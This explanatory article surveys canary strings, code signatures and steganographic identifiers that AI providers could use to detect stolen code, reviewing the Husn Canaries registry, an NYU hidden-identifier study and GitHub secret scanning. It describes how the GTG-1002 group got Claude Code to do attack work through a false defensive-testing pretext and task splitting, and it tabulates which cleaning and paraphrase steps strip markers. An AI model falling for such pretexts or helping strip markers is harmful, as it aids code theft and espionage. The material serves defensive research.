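# Canary strings and code signatures for detecting AI misuse in software, and how attackers remove them

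## What canary strings and code signatures are, and who looks for them

Canary strings and code signatures help identify where text or source code came from. Canary strings are named after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of gas. Security teams use these markers to detect theft, and publishers of AI tests use them to keep test questions out of training data. More recently, security researchers have proposed that companies running AI models look for them too. A thief can ask an AI model to find weaknesses in stolen source code, and the code's owner won't know because the model runs on someone else's servers.

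A *marker* is any feature of code or text that can identify it as coming from a sensitive system. A *code signature* is a distinctive marker that is already in the code, such as an internal function name, a protocol identifier or an oddly worded error message that occurs only in one company's code. A *canary string* is a unique string that the owner plants so that its appearance elsewhere reveals where the material came from. The *provider* is the company that runs an AI model and receives the text users send to it. An *intake check* is a test that the provider runs on incoming text before or while the model processes it.

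### The fact that a request leaves out

An engineer might paste two thousand lines of payment software into a coding assistant and ask for a list of security flaws, which is ordinary, useful work. A thief would make the same request with the same code, so the provider can't tell the two apart by the wording. It can ask who the user is and why he wants to know, but it has little way of checking the answer.

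A 2025 espionage campaign depended on this weakness. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by the company's estimate carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

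The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave each job to a separate instance of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to get under way, but Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, and a more patient operator would presumably have stood out less. The detection that Anthropic describes did not rely on markers.

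Markers might not have stopped GTG-1002, because scanning a network from outside puts little of the victim's own text in front of the model. They might have worked better in the later stages. Against one technology company, the group had Claude query internal databases and sort the results for proprietary information, so the model was processing the victim's material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated. It also describes a theft better suited to markers, in which a suspected Russian espionage group stole a complete proprietary software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. A kit like that has one maker, so its files are probably full of names that appear nowhere else.

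A marker shows whose system the model is looking at, but not who is making the request, so the owner's own security team will set off the same marker as a thief. Still, the provider no longer has to rely entirely on the user's story. If an operator claims to have a client's permission to test its systems, the provider can use the marker to identify the client and ask it to confirm the claim.

### One marked file, from owner to alert

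Two papers describe detailed designs for this idea. *Husn Canaries* (Hussein and Samy, 2025) describes a prototype *registry* from the security firm IOActive. Providers consult this list of markers, which also records each marker's owner and the action that owner wants. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of hidden identifiers at New York University. A marked file follows much the same route in both designs.

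A payments company might mark a file that handles card transactions by picking out a function name that appears only in that file or by planting an identifier in it. The company has to record which marker is in which file, because an alert is far more useful if it can be traced to a particular file. In the New York design, the company also holds a secret key, which it uses to compute a different identifier for each file.

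An attacker then copies the file. The scheme doesn't require him to know about the marker, and the owner would prefer that he didn't. Raz and colleagues, however, assume he may know that this class of defence exists and roughly which methods it uses, but not the owner's key or particular settings. Hussein and Samy close their matching service to ordinary users because an attacker who could query it freely could find out which of his files carried markers.

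He pastes the file into an AI service, and the provider runs its intake check. The provider or another party must know what to look for. With the IOActive registry, the provider sends the incoming text, or short values computed from it, to the registry service, which does the comparison. In the New York design, the provider extracts any hidden identifier itself and checks it against a list of valid ones or with the owner's public key. In both designs, the owner doesn't have to give the provider a copy of the protected files in advance.

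If the check finds a match, the provider also needs to know what the owner wants done. The owner may have asked for a silent alert, a pause until somebody approves, or a refusal. The alert can include the time and a pseudonymous identifier for the user's workspace. The payments company then learns that someone is using a copy of its file with a certain provider, perhaps from a personal account and a machine it has never seen, but it may not learn who. Hussein and Samy treat such an alert as an early sign of compromise and a reason to start an investigation, which seems proportionate.

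### Three things that share a name

People who speak of canaries in this field may mean any of three devices, and the differences lie mostly in who does the looking.

The oldest of these is the *honeytoken*, which is planted data with no legitimate use, such as a fake credential, that raises an alarm when someone uses or accesses it. Long before computers, map-makers similarly drew fake towns and roads to catch competitors copying their maps. In *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Cliff Stoll describes planting files to track a German hacker, with a postal address in them where the hacker could write for more. The word came later, and Augusto Paes de Barros used it on 21 February 2003 in an email to a mailing list on intrusion detection. He meant information that should never move over a network, so finding it there means something is wrong. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the email the same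 day to a list about honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract intruders.

A Symantec article (2003) gives two examples. In the first, a hospital adds a medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is probably prying. In the second, a shop stores an invented credit card number among the real ones, and a sensor scans its network traffic for that number.

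Many later honeytokens instead alert their owner when an intruder uses them. In 2015, Thinkst introduced *Canarytokens.org*, a free service that issues unique web addresses and hostnames. An owner might leave one of these links in an unread email. If someone steals the mailbox and opens the link, their computer contacts the service, which notifies the owner. Companies now plant tokens in bulk. Grafana Labs, a software firm, reports deploying tens of thousands, including fake cloud-service keys for individual code repositories.

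Tokens that send their owner an alert work badly for detecting stolen code pasted into a chat window, because pasting text does not open the links or try the passwords in it. An attacker who knows where the alert goes can also block it. Thinkst acknowledges this problem with its own domain and advises owners to run a private server. Raz and colleagues add that AI services tend to strip the active content that some tokens need.

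The benchmark canary string has an unrelated origin. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a model trained on the answers can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. The makers of BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, therefore marked its tasks with a unique string and asked developers to discard any training document that contained it. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain that the string can also help detect such training, because a model that can produce it has probably trained on the associated test. They also note that benchmark makers apply the strings unevenly, that anyone can strip them out, and that tests often draw on older sources that never had one.

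Accounts differ on how widely benchmark makers have adopted canary strings. *Excess Separability* (2026) says adoption has not spread, and names four prominent benchmarks without a string (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU). The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says the practice did spread, and that many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench original so that existing filters would catch them too. The four benchmarks without strings all came out before the BIG-bench paper, so they are weak evidence about what benchmark makers did afterwards. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, still uses a canary string, placing it both in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished set of questions. Its maintainers search a model's output for exact copies and then for near misses, since a model may reproduce a memorised string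 with a character changed. If the model's developers never had access to the repository, a match points to a leak of the private questions.

Markers for an intake check identify a source, as benchmark strings do, and are meant to expose misuse, as honeytokens do. They don't need to contact a server, because the arrival of the text is enough to trigger an alert. Their closest precedent is probably the fake card number that a sensor watches for, but here the sensor is on the provider's network instead of the victim's.

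### Visible markers, and four tests for them

Hussein and Samy call their patterns "invisible", meaning hard to notice. Some of the New York identifiers are more literally invisible because they consist of characters that take up no width on a screen. For the purpose of removal, though, both are *visible* in the sense that the signal is in data the attacker holds, whether or not he has noticed it. By contrast, GTG-1002 was detected through its sustained activity. The group could have run a shorter campaign, but it could not edit Anthropic's records. Anyone who holds a file can alter it, so in principle an attacker can remove any visible marker. The practical questions are how much work removal takes and what it does to the file.

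A marker is useful only if someone reads it and it survives handling, is rare elsewhere and is hard to recognise.

A marker has to survive ordinary copying as well as deliberate change. Editors re-wrap lines, word processors swap quotation marks, and people copy only a few files from a large repository. Hussein and Samy reject the most obvious marker, a notice at the top of the repository forbidding AI use, partly because it is lost when someone copies only some of the files. Subtler markers have the same problem if an attacker submits small fragments, since a fragment without a marker won't trigger detection. GTG-1002's habit of dividing its work suggests an attacker might do this. Hussein and Samy propose spreading markers across many parts of the code.

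It is easy to make a long random string rare, but harder with a function name, because programmers tend to choose the same words. A string can also become less rare over time. A benchmark string is unique when its makers publish it, but bloggers then quote it, and a model may have learned it from their posts without seeing the test. Zhang and colleagues count this among the likely false positives.

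Making a marker hard to recognise can make it less distinctive. A unique random string tends to catch the eye, while a plausible function name blends in but may well exist in someone else's software. Even a well-disguised marker can become recognisable over time. Zeltser notes in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that researchers have catalogued the fingerprints of the tokens Thinkst hosts, and suggests that owners facing a sophisticated attacker consider hosting their own. The BIG-bench string is easy to recognise by design, because every developer has to know it in order to filter on it. This is not a problem when developers want to filter, but it would make the string close to useless against a thief.

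A canary string's owner also depends on someone else to look for it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, and that Google, according to Dave Orr, chooses not to filter on such strings and relies on other methods. A reply to the post defends this choice on the grounds that searching for the test questions themselves also catches copies that have lost the string. That may well be the better filter, but the string still reached the training data intact and had no effect there because nobody was looking for it. Markers for an intake check face the same risk, and in December 2025 Hussein and Samy listed providers' willingness to take part among the limitations of their design.

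When a thief runs a model on his own hardware, nothing looks for canary strings or signatures, and both designs put that case out of scope. Raz and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that attackers mostly use cloud services, and that malware calls outside models to avoid carrying a large one onto the victim's machines. The argument is persuasive for malware working inside a victim's network, but less so for someone who already has the code on his own machines and can take his time.

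## Recognising sensitive code by signatures it already contains

Husn Canaries, the registry that Hussein and Samy propose, relies mostly on code signatures, which the code already contains, so a company can register most of its markers without editing any files.

The registry is meant to detect four kinds of people: employees who use AI tools on code their employer has restricted, contractors who keep a copy after their contract ends, attackers who steal code, and anyone else who ends up with a copy, such as someone who received an archive by mistake. A company can partly control what employees and contractors do on its own machines and network, but it has no control over a thief's laptop. Hussein and Samy argue that only the AI provider can see all four.

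### From registration to response

The owner first registers patterns, which can be pieces of text, function or variable names, file names or longer snippets of code. The registry also accepts planted canary strings, which Hussein and Samy call honeypots. In their example, an invented company called Acme registers every function whose name begins with `acme_internal_`, along with the class that contains its encryption code. It also blocks any file whose name ends in `.secrets.yaml`. Many other companies could have a file like that, and a registry that accepted this last pattern would stop them from working on their own code.

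Hussein and Samy prefer existing names to a banner comment such as "Do not use with AI", partly because a partial copy may leave the banner out. A banner also shows an attacker what sets off the check, and people may copy it into tutorials and sample code, where it causes false alarms. A function name is harder to remove because other parts of the program refer to it, and a careless change breaks the build. This last argument is weaker for comments, which they also suggest registering, because a program runs the same without them. It also matters less if a thief only wants the code analysed, not run.

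The provider queries the registry at two points. One is when it indexes a project, which means reading through the files so that the model can search them. The other is when it handles a request, for instance when a user opens a file or asks about it. For each file or chunk, the provider sends the content or values computed from it, with details such as the file path. The registry compares the content with every owner's patterns and returns one of four decisions:

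- **Clear:** the provider carries on as normal. An owner can choose this for patterns it only wants to count.
- **Notify:** the work continues, and the registry logs the match and alerts the owner.
- **Require approval:** the provider pauses the session until an authorised reviewer approves or refuses.
- **Block:** the provider refuses to analyse the code and shows the user a message.

Owners receive alerts through a dashboard or their existing security tools. Hussein and Samy advise owners to start new patterns on "notify", check how often the matches are right, and move only the reliable ones to "block". A provider can also wait for two or more independent matches in a session before interrupting anyone.

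The messages to users seem better suited to employees than to thieves. In the proposed flow, the provider shows a banner even for "notify", and the prototype's "block" message names the owner and gives a reference number. An employee who has made a mistake needs that information, but it also reveals to a thief, who can't query the registry himself, that the code contains a marker. An owner worried mainly about theft would probably want "notify" without the banner.

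### What the Claude Code prototype tested

Hussein and Samy built a working version for Claude Code using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Their tool receives the contents of each file that Claude Code indexes and passes them to a small registry, which returns a decision. To test it, they made a demonstration project with canary strings in its comments and variables.

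The registry detected the planted strings as soon as Claude Code indexed the project, and alerts appeared on the dashboard shortly afterwards. A "block" decision stopped the analysis even mid-session. The check worked the same way on source code, configuration files and documentation.

This shows that the parts can work together, but the test was easy. The researchers had planted and registered the strings themselves, so a match was almost certain. They report no detection rate or false-positive rate, and nobody tried to evade the check. The demonstration also does not show how often an ordinary function name from one company would appear in another's code, which matters a great deal for a design based on existing names.

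The check also ran where a thief could avoid it. An MCP tool is an integration on the user's side, and a thief has no reason to connect one that reports him. Hussein and Samy make much the same objection to editor plug-ins and network filters, which a user can avoid by changing tools or devices. Their proposal needs the check to run inside the provider's own systems, where users can't disconnect it. They say the prototype mirrors the architecture a provider would adopt. Its exchange of messages probably does, but it lacks the protection against bypass because they could not build the check into a provider's systems themselves.

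### Matching without sharing the source

In the simplest version, the provider sends the text itself to the registry. That would give another company the code of every customer, nearly all of whom have stolen nothing. Hussein and Samy therefore prefer that providers send *fingerprints*, short values computed from code so that copies can be matched without comparing the full text.

The usual tool for this is a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but even a small change to the text gives an unrelated number, so a hash of a whole file finds only exact copies. To find partial copies, the provider can hash short, overlapping sequences of *tokens* (the names, numbers and symbols that make up code). The line `total = price * quantity + tax` has seven tokens, so it contains three overlapping sequences of five. Before hashing, the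 provider normalises the code, for instance by removing comments and extra spaces, so that these don't prevent a match.

A file has almost as many of these sequences as it has tokens, so storing a hash for each would make the registry very large. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to keep only some of the hashes and still be certain of finding any sufficiently long copy. The method slides a window along the list of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. Neighbouring windows overlap, so they often have the same smallest hash, and the method stores it only once.

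Suppose each sequence has k = 5 tokens and each window has w = 8 hashes. A run of 12 tokens contains eight sequences of five, starting at tokens 1 to 8, and their hashes fill exactly one window. If the hashes are 61, 23, 88, 40, 12, 95, 37 and 70, the method keeps the smallest, 12. If someone pastes a file containing the same 12 tokens into an AI service, the provider computes the same eight hashes and keeps 12 again, whatever comes before or after the tokens, so the registry is certain to find the match. In general, the guarantee covers any shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens. The method may also catch a run of 5 to 11 tokens, depending on which hashes it keeps, but it can't match fewer than five.

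The share of hashes kept can be worked out from two neighbouring windows, which together cover nine hashes. When the window moves one place to the right, the method keeps a new hash only if the smallest of the nine is at one end. If it is at the left end, it has just dropped out of the window, and the method must choose another. If it is at the right end, it has just entered the window and replaces the previous choice. With random hashes, each case has a probability of 1/9, so the method keeps about 2/9 of the hashes, or 22 percent. A file of 2,000 tokens has 1,996 sequences, and the registry would store about 444 hashes for it. For a window of w hashes, the share kept is about 2/(w + 1). Schleimer and colleagues prove that no method choosing from the contents of one window at a time can keep less than 1.5/(w + 1), about 17 percent here.

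Another test applied winnowing to 500,000 web pages, using sequences of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes. Winnowing kept 1.99 percent of the hashes, against a predicted 1.98 percent. A simpler rule, keeping every hash divisible by 50, selected about as many but left one stretch of more than 29,900 characters without a fingerprint, so a passage copied from that stretch would have gone unnoticed.

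Five tokens would probably be too few for a real registry. *On the Lexical Distinguishability of Source Code* (2015) summarises earlier work by Gabel and Su, which found that software generally has few unique token sequences of a fixed length. Schleimer and colleagues recommend using the smallest sequence length, k, that removes coincidental matches. While running MOSS, a service that looks for plagiarism in programming assignments, they found that false matches became common when k was even slightly below the right value. They describe this as informal experience. A provider checking millions of unrelated projects might need a higher value than a teacher checking one class.

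MOSS also discards matches with code that the teacher gave to the whole class. A registry would similarly have to ignore licence notices and open-source libraries that the owner has copied into its project. MOSS replaces every variable name with the same placeholder so that it can still match code after variables are renamed. If a registry did this to function names too, it would erase the company-specific names that Hussein and Samy want to match, so a provider would have to compute one set of fingerprints with the names and another without them.

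Fingerprints also hide short signatures less well than they seem to. Anyone who obtains the registry's list can hash likely function names and see which ones match. A *keyed hash* prevents this guessing because its result depends on a secret key as well as the text. Hussein and Samy suggest that owners of especially sensitive code register keyed hashes, made with a standard method called HMAC, so that the registry never sees the signatures.

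They don't say who would hold the key. The provider presumably needs it, because incoming text has to be hashed with the same key. If a thousand owners each had their own key, the provider would have to hash every sequence a thousand times. A single shared key would take much less computation, but anyone who obtained it could try to guess every owner's signatures. Hashing also rules out simple wildcards. The provider can't tell from the hash of a full function name that the name begins with `acme_internal_`, so Acme would have to register its functions one by one or have the provider hash the beginnings of names as well.

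### Choosing signatures and renewing them

Some function and class names identify their origin much better than others. For *Using the Uniqueness of Global Identifiers to Determine the Provenance of Python*, Sun, German and Zacchiroli (2023) collected these names from 244,000 packages in the main public index of Python software. Of the 11.2 million different names, 76 percent occurred in only one package. But a name picked at random from a random package was unique only 32 percent of the time, because the common names appear in so many packages (`main` alone appeared in 53,413).

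An owner should therefore check even an odd-looking name before registering it. Public code is a sensible place to start, but it can't show which names other companies use in private. Combinations of names are safer than single names. Sun and colleagues found that three infrequent names narrowed the origin to at most three packages in 89 percent of cases. They also tried to trace Python programs in the Debian operating system back to the public index. With three names from a single file, they found the right source for about 70 percent of the programs, and about 80 percent of their answers were correct. Using names from three files raised these figures to about 80 and 90 percent. The results support waiting for several matches before blocking anyone, though Sun and colleagues note that their method may fail against people who disguise copied code.

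Hussein and Samy suggest taking signatures from shared libraries and logging code, because names from these appear throughout a project. They also suggest adding canary strings to the most security-sensitive parts. File names are less reliable as signatures because code pasted into a chat window usually doesn't include them.

Finally, a signature has to survive *refactoring*, the routine reorganisation of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Hussein and Samy propose an automated job called canary mining, which scores candidate names and strings for rarity, spread and likely survival. Their examples of durable signatures are public programming interfaces, widely used configuration keys and fixed error messages. Public interfaces seem a poor choice for detecting theft. A payments company rarely changes the function names its customers rely on, but those customers use the same names in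 their own software, so they would trigger the alarm whenever they asked an AI model for help with it. An internal name that many files use is probably a better compromise.

Even good signatures disappear as programmers change the code. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 open-source TypeScript projects. Half of all lines were changed, deleted or moved to another file within 1.3 years. When he followed lines through moves and rewrites, half lasted at least 3.0 years. A signature that consists of one exact line should typically last somewhere between these two figures, because it still matches after a move but may not match after a rewrite. A function name can last longer than any one line that contains it. Gurov excluded comments, so his figures don't show how long a registered comment would last.

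Lines are also often deleted together. In one of Gurov's samples, about a quarter of all lines were first affected by the deletion of their whole file or of more than twenty lines in it at once. An owner who takes every signature from one module could therefore lose them all in a single change. Older lines seem to be a safer choice. In 89 long-lived projects, Spinellis and colleagues found that lines were most likely to be deleted soon after they were written, and that their median life was about 2.4 years (summarised in *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, Gurov 2026).

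Hussein and Samy recommend checking regularly that registered signatures are still in the code and updating the set when they are not. The owner should add new signatures without deleting the old ones, because a copy stolen earlier still contains the old ones. If the owner records when each signature entered and left the code, a match could also help date the theft.

### Secret scanning as a working precedent

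GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, already runs a similar registry. It scans for the secret keys that software uses to log in to online services, which programmers often publish by accident. Tech Monitor reports that the scans found 39 million exposed secrets in 2024.

GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* explains how a service company can take part. The company gives GitHub a regular expression (a pattern describing the format of its keys), a test account and a web address for reports. When GitHub finds a match in public code, it sends the key and, usually, its location to that address. The company is expected to verify that the report came from GitHub, cancel the key and warn the customer. It can also tell GitHub whether the key was genuine, and may send a hash instead of the key.

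GitHub keeps expanding the programme. Its *Secret scanning updates* (2025) lists 24 new types of secret added in a single month, and its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) names the software company Lovable Labs as a new partner. GitHub can also stop a programmer from uploading a recognised key. *Secret protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) lists the AI company Anthropic's keys among those GitHub can check for validity.

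Secret scanning shows that a large platform can search for other companies' patterns and report matches to them. Keys are much easier to recognise than stolen code, though, because their makers can design them to be easy to find. GitHub recommends a unique prefix, a long random string and a checksum, which is a value computed from the rest of the key that helps to rule out chance matches. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) describes adding prefixes to the site's own keys and encourages users to replace old keys with ones that scanning can find. These prefixes can be conspicuous without making the keys less useful, whereas a thief who notices a signature in stolen code could remove it.

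Even these formats need maintenance. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that one kind of key would keep its prefix but grow from 40 characters to about 520, and warned that expressions written for the old format might miss the new one. The following month, GitHub (2026) recommended an expression that matched both formats, then had to revise that guidance. Ordinary code has no such fixed prefix, and its programmers may rename a function without knowing that anyone has registered it.

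GitHub can often check whether a key it has found is still active, which helps the recipient decide what to deal with first. No similar check can confirm that a function name came from stolen code, so the owner has to investigate. A leaked key is useless once the service company cancels it, but a payments company can't cancel source code that a thief already has. It can instead replace any passwords in the code and look for weaknesses the thief might find.

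The most important difference may be who receives the alert. When GitHub finds a partner's key in public code, it informs the company that issued the key. In a private repository with scanning switched on, it alerts the repository's administrators and the person who uploaded the key. Under Husn, a provider would have to tell an outside company about material in a customer's private session. GitHub does something slightly similar when it reports keys found in unlisted gists, which are snippets that anyone with the link can open. Reading a private conversation with an AI model on behalf of a third party goes much further, and GitHub's programme offers little evidence that customers would accept it.

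## Planting hidden identifiers in files, and which changes they survive

An owner who registers a function name can't be sure that nobody else uses it. Raz and colleagues avoid this problem by computing an identifier that is practically certain to be unique. They hide it in a text file, change the file in various ways, and check whether they can still read the identifier.

### An identifier that won't match by accident

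The owner computes a keyed hash of each file's path, or of another unique name, and keeps the first 128 bits. Two more bytes record the length so that a decoder stops in the right place, for a hidden message of 18 bytes. The provider keeps a list of valid numbers, and its intake check looks up any number it extracts in that list.

Suppose a thousand organisations each register 10,000 files, so that the list has 10^7 entries. A random 128-bit number equals any particular entry with a probability of 2^-128, so the chance that it matches anything on the list is at most

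10^7 × 2^-128 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-32.

A provider that extracted a billion random numbers a day would expect one accidental match in roughly 10^20 years.

The other version uses a digital signature instead of a list. The owner signs a four-byte file number with a private key and hides the number and signature together. The provider stores only the owner's public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so the owner can mark new files without telling the provider. With a thousand public keys, the chance of an accidental match is at most 10^3 × 2^-128, or about 2.9 × 10^-36.

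The signed message is 70 bytes long, almost four times the length of the other, which causes problems later. The file number is also rather short. Its four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, so an owner who marks 10,000 files has roughly a 1 percent chance that two of them share a number. A shared number wouldn't cause a false alarm, but the owner might not know which of the two files had leaked.

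Both calculations concern accidents, and neither applies to someone who deliberately copies a valid identifier into another file.

### Four ways to hide it

Three of the four carriers rely on Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. Many Unicode characters look the same as others, and some are invisible.

One carrier replaces each of the first 72 ordinary spaces in the file with one of four other kinds of space that look the same. Each replacement holds two bits, so 72 of them hold the 18-byte message. Another carrier inserts 72 zero-width characters, also chosen from four kinds, between the visible characters and spreads them evenly through the file.

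The third carrier swaps Latin letters for Cyrillic letters that look the same. A swapped letter stands for 1 and an unswapped one for 0. Raz and colleagues use 18 pairs of letters, and 35 to 40 percent of the characters in English prose belong to one of these pairs. The message has 144 bits, so it takes up roughly the first 400 characters.

These positions matter when someone copies only part of a file. A passage from the middle would contain none of the substituted spaces or look-alike letters, and only some of the zero-width characters. Raz and colleagues assume that whatever the attacker uploads contains the whole identifier, and don't test shorter excerpts. They suggest that repeating the identifier throughout the file might help.

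The fourth carrier is a new text generated by a language model, rather than an altered one. The choice of words encodes the identifier through *arithmetic coding*, which treats the identifier as a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the model estimates the probability of each possible next word, and the encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among the words in proportion to those probabilities.

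Suppose the hidden number is 0.62 and the text so far is "The server". The model gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "was" 0.3 and "has" 0.2, so "is" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, "was" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "has" from 0.8 to 1. The encoder writes "was" because 0.62 falls in its range. The number lies (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.4 of the way along that range, so the encoder uses 0.4 to choose the next word. If "slow" covers 0 to 0.25, "down" 0.25 to 0.6 and "offline" the rest, the text becomes "The server was down".

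A decoder with the same model can reverse this. The word "was" places the number between 0.5 and 0.8, and "down" narrows the range to between 0.575 and 0.68. Each further word narrows it again until the decoder has recovered every bit. In the study, each token the model wrote, usually a word or part of one, carried about 2.5 to 5 bits.

The decoder needs exactly the same model, starting text and settings as the encoder, and a single changed word can corrupt everything decoded after it. Raz and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because it is easy to run and gives reproducible results.

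### Marking real documents or generating decoys

The first three carriers can mark the owner's existing documents. Marking a file with all three takes less than a millisecond and doesn't change the visible text. The fourth can only produce decoys, because it generates the text itself. Raz and colleagues recommend adding zero-width characters and look-alike letters to these decoys as well.

A marked document protects material the owner cares about, but employees may have good reasons to open it, and one of them may paste it into an AI service without meaning harm. Employees have no such reason to open a decoy, which is a type of honeytoken, so a match is more suspicious. But a decoy only works if the thief takes and uploads it. Raz and colleagues suggest planting between 1,000 and 5,000 decoys in an organisation with 100,000 files.

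The study doesn't test whether people or AI models find the decoys convincing, and it doesn't cover producing realistic content at scale. Text from GPT-2 tends to become incoherent, so a careful reader would probably become suspicious. This may matter less if the thief relies on an AI service to tell him which files are valuable. The decoy then only needs to look interesting enough to upload, for which a good file name might be enough, and the intake check scans it before the model does.

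### What survived

For the main tests, Raz and colleagues took 100 English Wikipedia articles, cut each to about 3,000 characters, and marked them with each of the character-based carriers. They also generated 100 texts with GPT-2. They then applied 12 kinds of change, which they group into four tiers:

- Ordinary copying covers four changes that editors and clipboards make: tidying pasted text, re-wrapping lines, curling quotation marks and removing spaces at the ends of lines.
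- Standard sanitisation covers three changes that websites and security filters make for their own reasons: Unicode normalisation, merging runs of whitespace and removing invisible formatting characters.
- Targeted cleaning covers three changes by someone who suspects a hidden identifier. They are aimed at zero-width characters, look-alike letters, and everything outside the basic English character set, ASCII.
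- The last tier has two changes, the removal of punctuation and capitals, and paraphrase by a language model.

The table gives the recovery rate, the share of marked files whose identifier can still be read after a change. Every column except paraphrase shows the result of several changes applied in sequence.

| Carrier | Ordinary copying | Standard sanitisation | Targeted cleaning | All three in turn | Paraphrase |
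|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted spaces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-width characters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated text | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Spaces, zero-width and look-alikes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-width, look-alikes and generated text (recommended) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| All four together | 98% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

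The three character-based carriers together reach 100 percent through standard sanitisation, but only because the look-alike letters survive. The substituted spaces and the zero-width characters both drop to 0 percent on their own. Raz and colleagues write in their abstract that all methods reach 100 percent through it, which is not true of these two carriers separately.

Unicode normalisation and the merging of whitespace each turn substituted spaces back into ordinary ones, but neither affects zero-width characters. Removing formatting characters deletes the zero-width characters but leaves the substituted spaces in place. Look-alike letters survive normalisation because it only merges characters that Unicode treats as equivalent. *Data interference* (2025) explains that look-alikes have different meanings in the standard even when nobody can tell them apart by eye. For example, a Cyrillic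 "a" and a Latin "a" are different letters in Unicode.

Many services automatically clean incoming text in these ways, so a provider would have to run its intake check before any of its own software cleaned the text.

Removing punctuation and capitals destroyed the identifier in every generated text and in 92 percent of the files marked with look-alike letters, but left the substituted spaces and zero-width characters intact. Deleting all non-ASCII characters wiped out all three character-based carriers but left the identifier readable in 98 percent of the generated texts. No single change milder than paraphrasing defeated all four carriers, which is the main argument for combining them.

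Each identifier either survived whole or disappeared completely, because the changes apply to every character of a given kind and so rarely leave part of one behind. Error-correcting codes, which can rebuild a partly damaged message, would therefore not help, and neither would adding more copies in the same carrier.

A rule that removes all zero-width characters will remove them from every file, so testing 100 files gives little more information than testing one. The recommended mix scored 97 percent because three texts failed, and Raz and colleagues trace such losses to GPT-2's vocabulary, which occasionally produces characters outside ASCII. The 97 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a real attacker would fail.

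Raz and colleagues call paraphrase the hard limit of their design, but argue that it has drawbacks for the attacker. He can't tell which files are marked, so he has to run his own model over all of them. The rewriting may lose the passwords, settings or exact code he was looking for. Security software may also notice a large model running on the victim's machines, though not on the attacker's own.

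Losing detail is a serious drawback for a configuration file, where one wrong character can make a password useless. It matters much less for a design document that the attacker only wants summarised.

### How an extra layer cut 97 percent to zero

The recommended mix leaves out the substituted spaces. When Raz and colleagues added them and kept the other three layers the same, recovery after targeted cleaning fell from 97 percent to 0.

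This cleaning deletes characters outside ASCII, including the substituted spaces. Because these replaced ordinary spaces, deleting them leaves nothing between the words, and "the card number" becomes "thecardnumber". The decoder for generated text has to retrace the model's choices exactly and can't do so once the words have run together. The other two layers don't cause this problem. Removing an inserted zero-width character restores the original text, as does changing a Cyrillic letter back to its Latin lookalike.

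Oddly, the four-layer version did much better when ordinary copying and standard sanitisation came before the targeted cleaning, with 96 percent recovery. Unicode normalisation had already turned the substituted spaces back into ordinary ones, so the targeted cleaning had none to delete.

Raz and colleagues conclude that anything added on top of generated text must be exactly reversible. They also point out that an attacker could avoid the helpful order. They tested the recommended mix with the targeted changes in only one order, so its 97 percent result may also depend on order.

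### Speed and false alarms

Character-based markers take little computing time for both sides. Extracting and checking all three took about half a millisecond per file on an ordinary processor. Generated text is slower, even on a graphics card. With the recommended mix and the shorter identifier, creating a decoy took 1.4 seconds on average and reading one took 0.19 seconds. With the signed identifier, creating one took 4.0 seconds and reading one took 0.51 seconds. An owner would therefore need about 4 hours to create 10,000 decoys with the shorter identifier, or 11 hours with the signed one, which is acceptable for a job that rarely has to be repeated.

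The provider's computing time is more of a concern. Almost all requests contain no marker, and the provider would have to run the slow decoder on nearly all of them unless it found a way to give up early. A million requests of about this size would take some 54 hours of graphics card time. Raz and colleagues suggest that the check could stop at the first verified match, which would usually be character-based and take less than a millisecond, but this would save time only on the few requests that contain a marker.

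The decoder's secret settings could multiply the decoding time, much as separate keys would multiply the time to check hashed signatures. If a thousand owners each chose their own settings, a provider might have to decode each request a thousand times, which would take about three minutes.

Signed identifiers were also less reliable in generated text. The decoder recovered only 82 percent of them from unaltered text, compared with 99 percent of the shorter identifiers, because a longer text gives GPT-2 more chances to produce a troublesome character. Raz and colleagues say that both kinds of identifier did equally well in the survival tests, which seems inconsistent with these figures. The recommended mix did better than signed identifiers, at 95 percent. An owner can also check each decoy after making it and replace those that fail.

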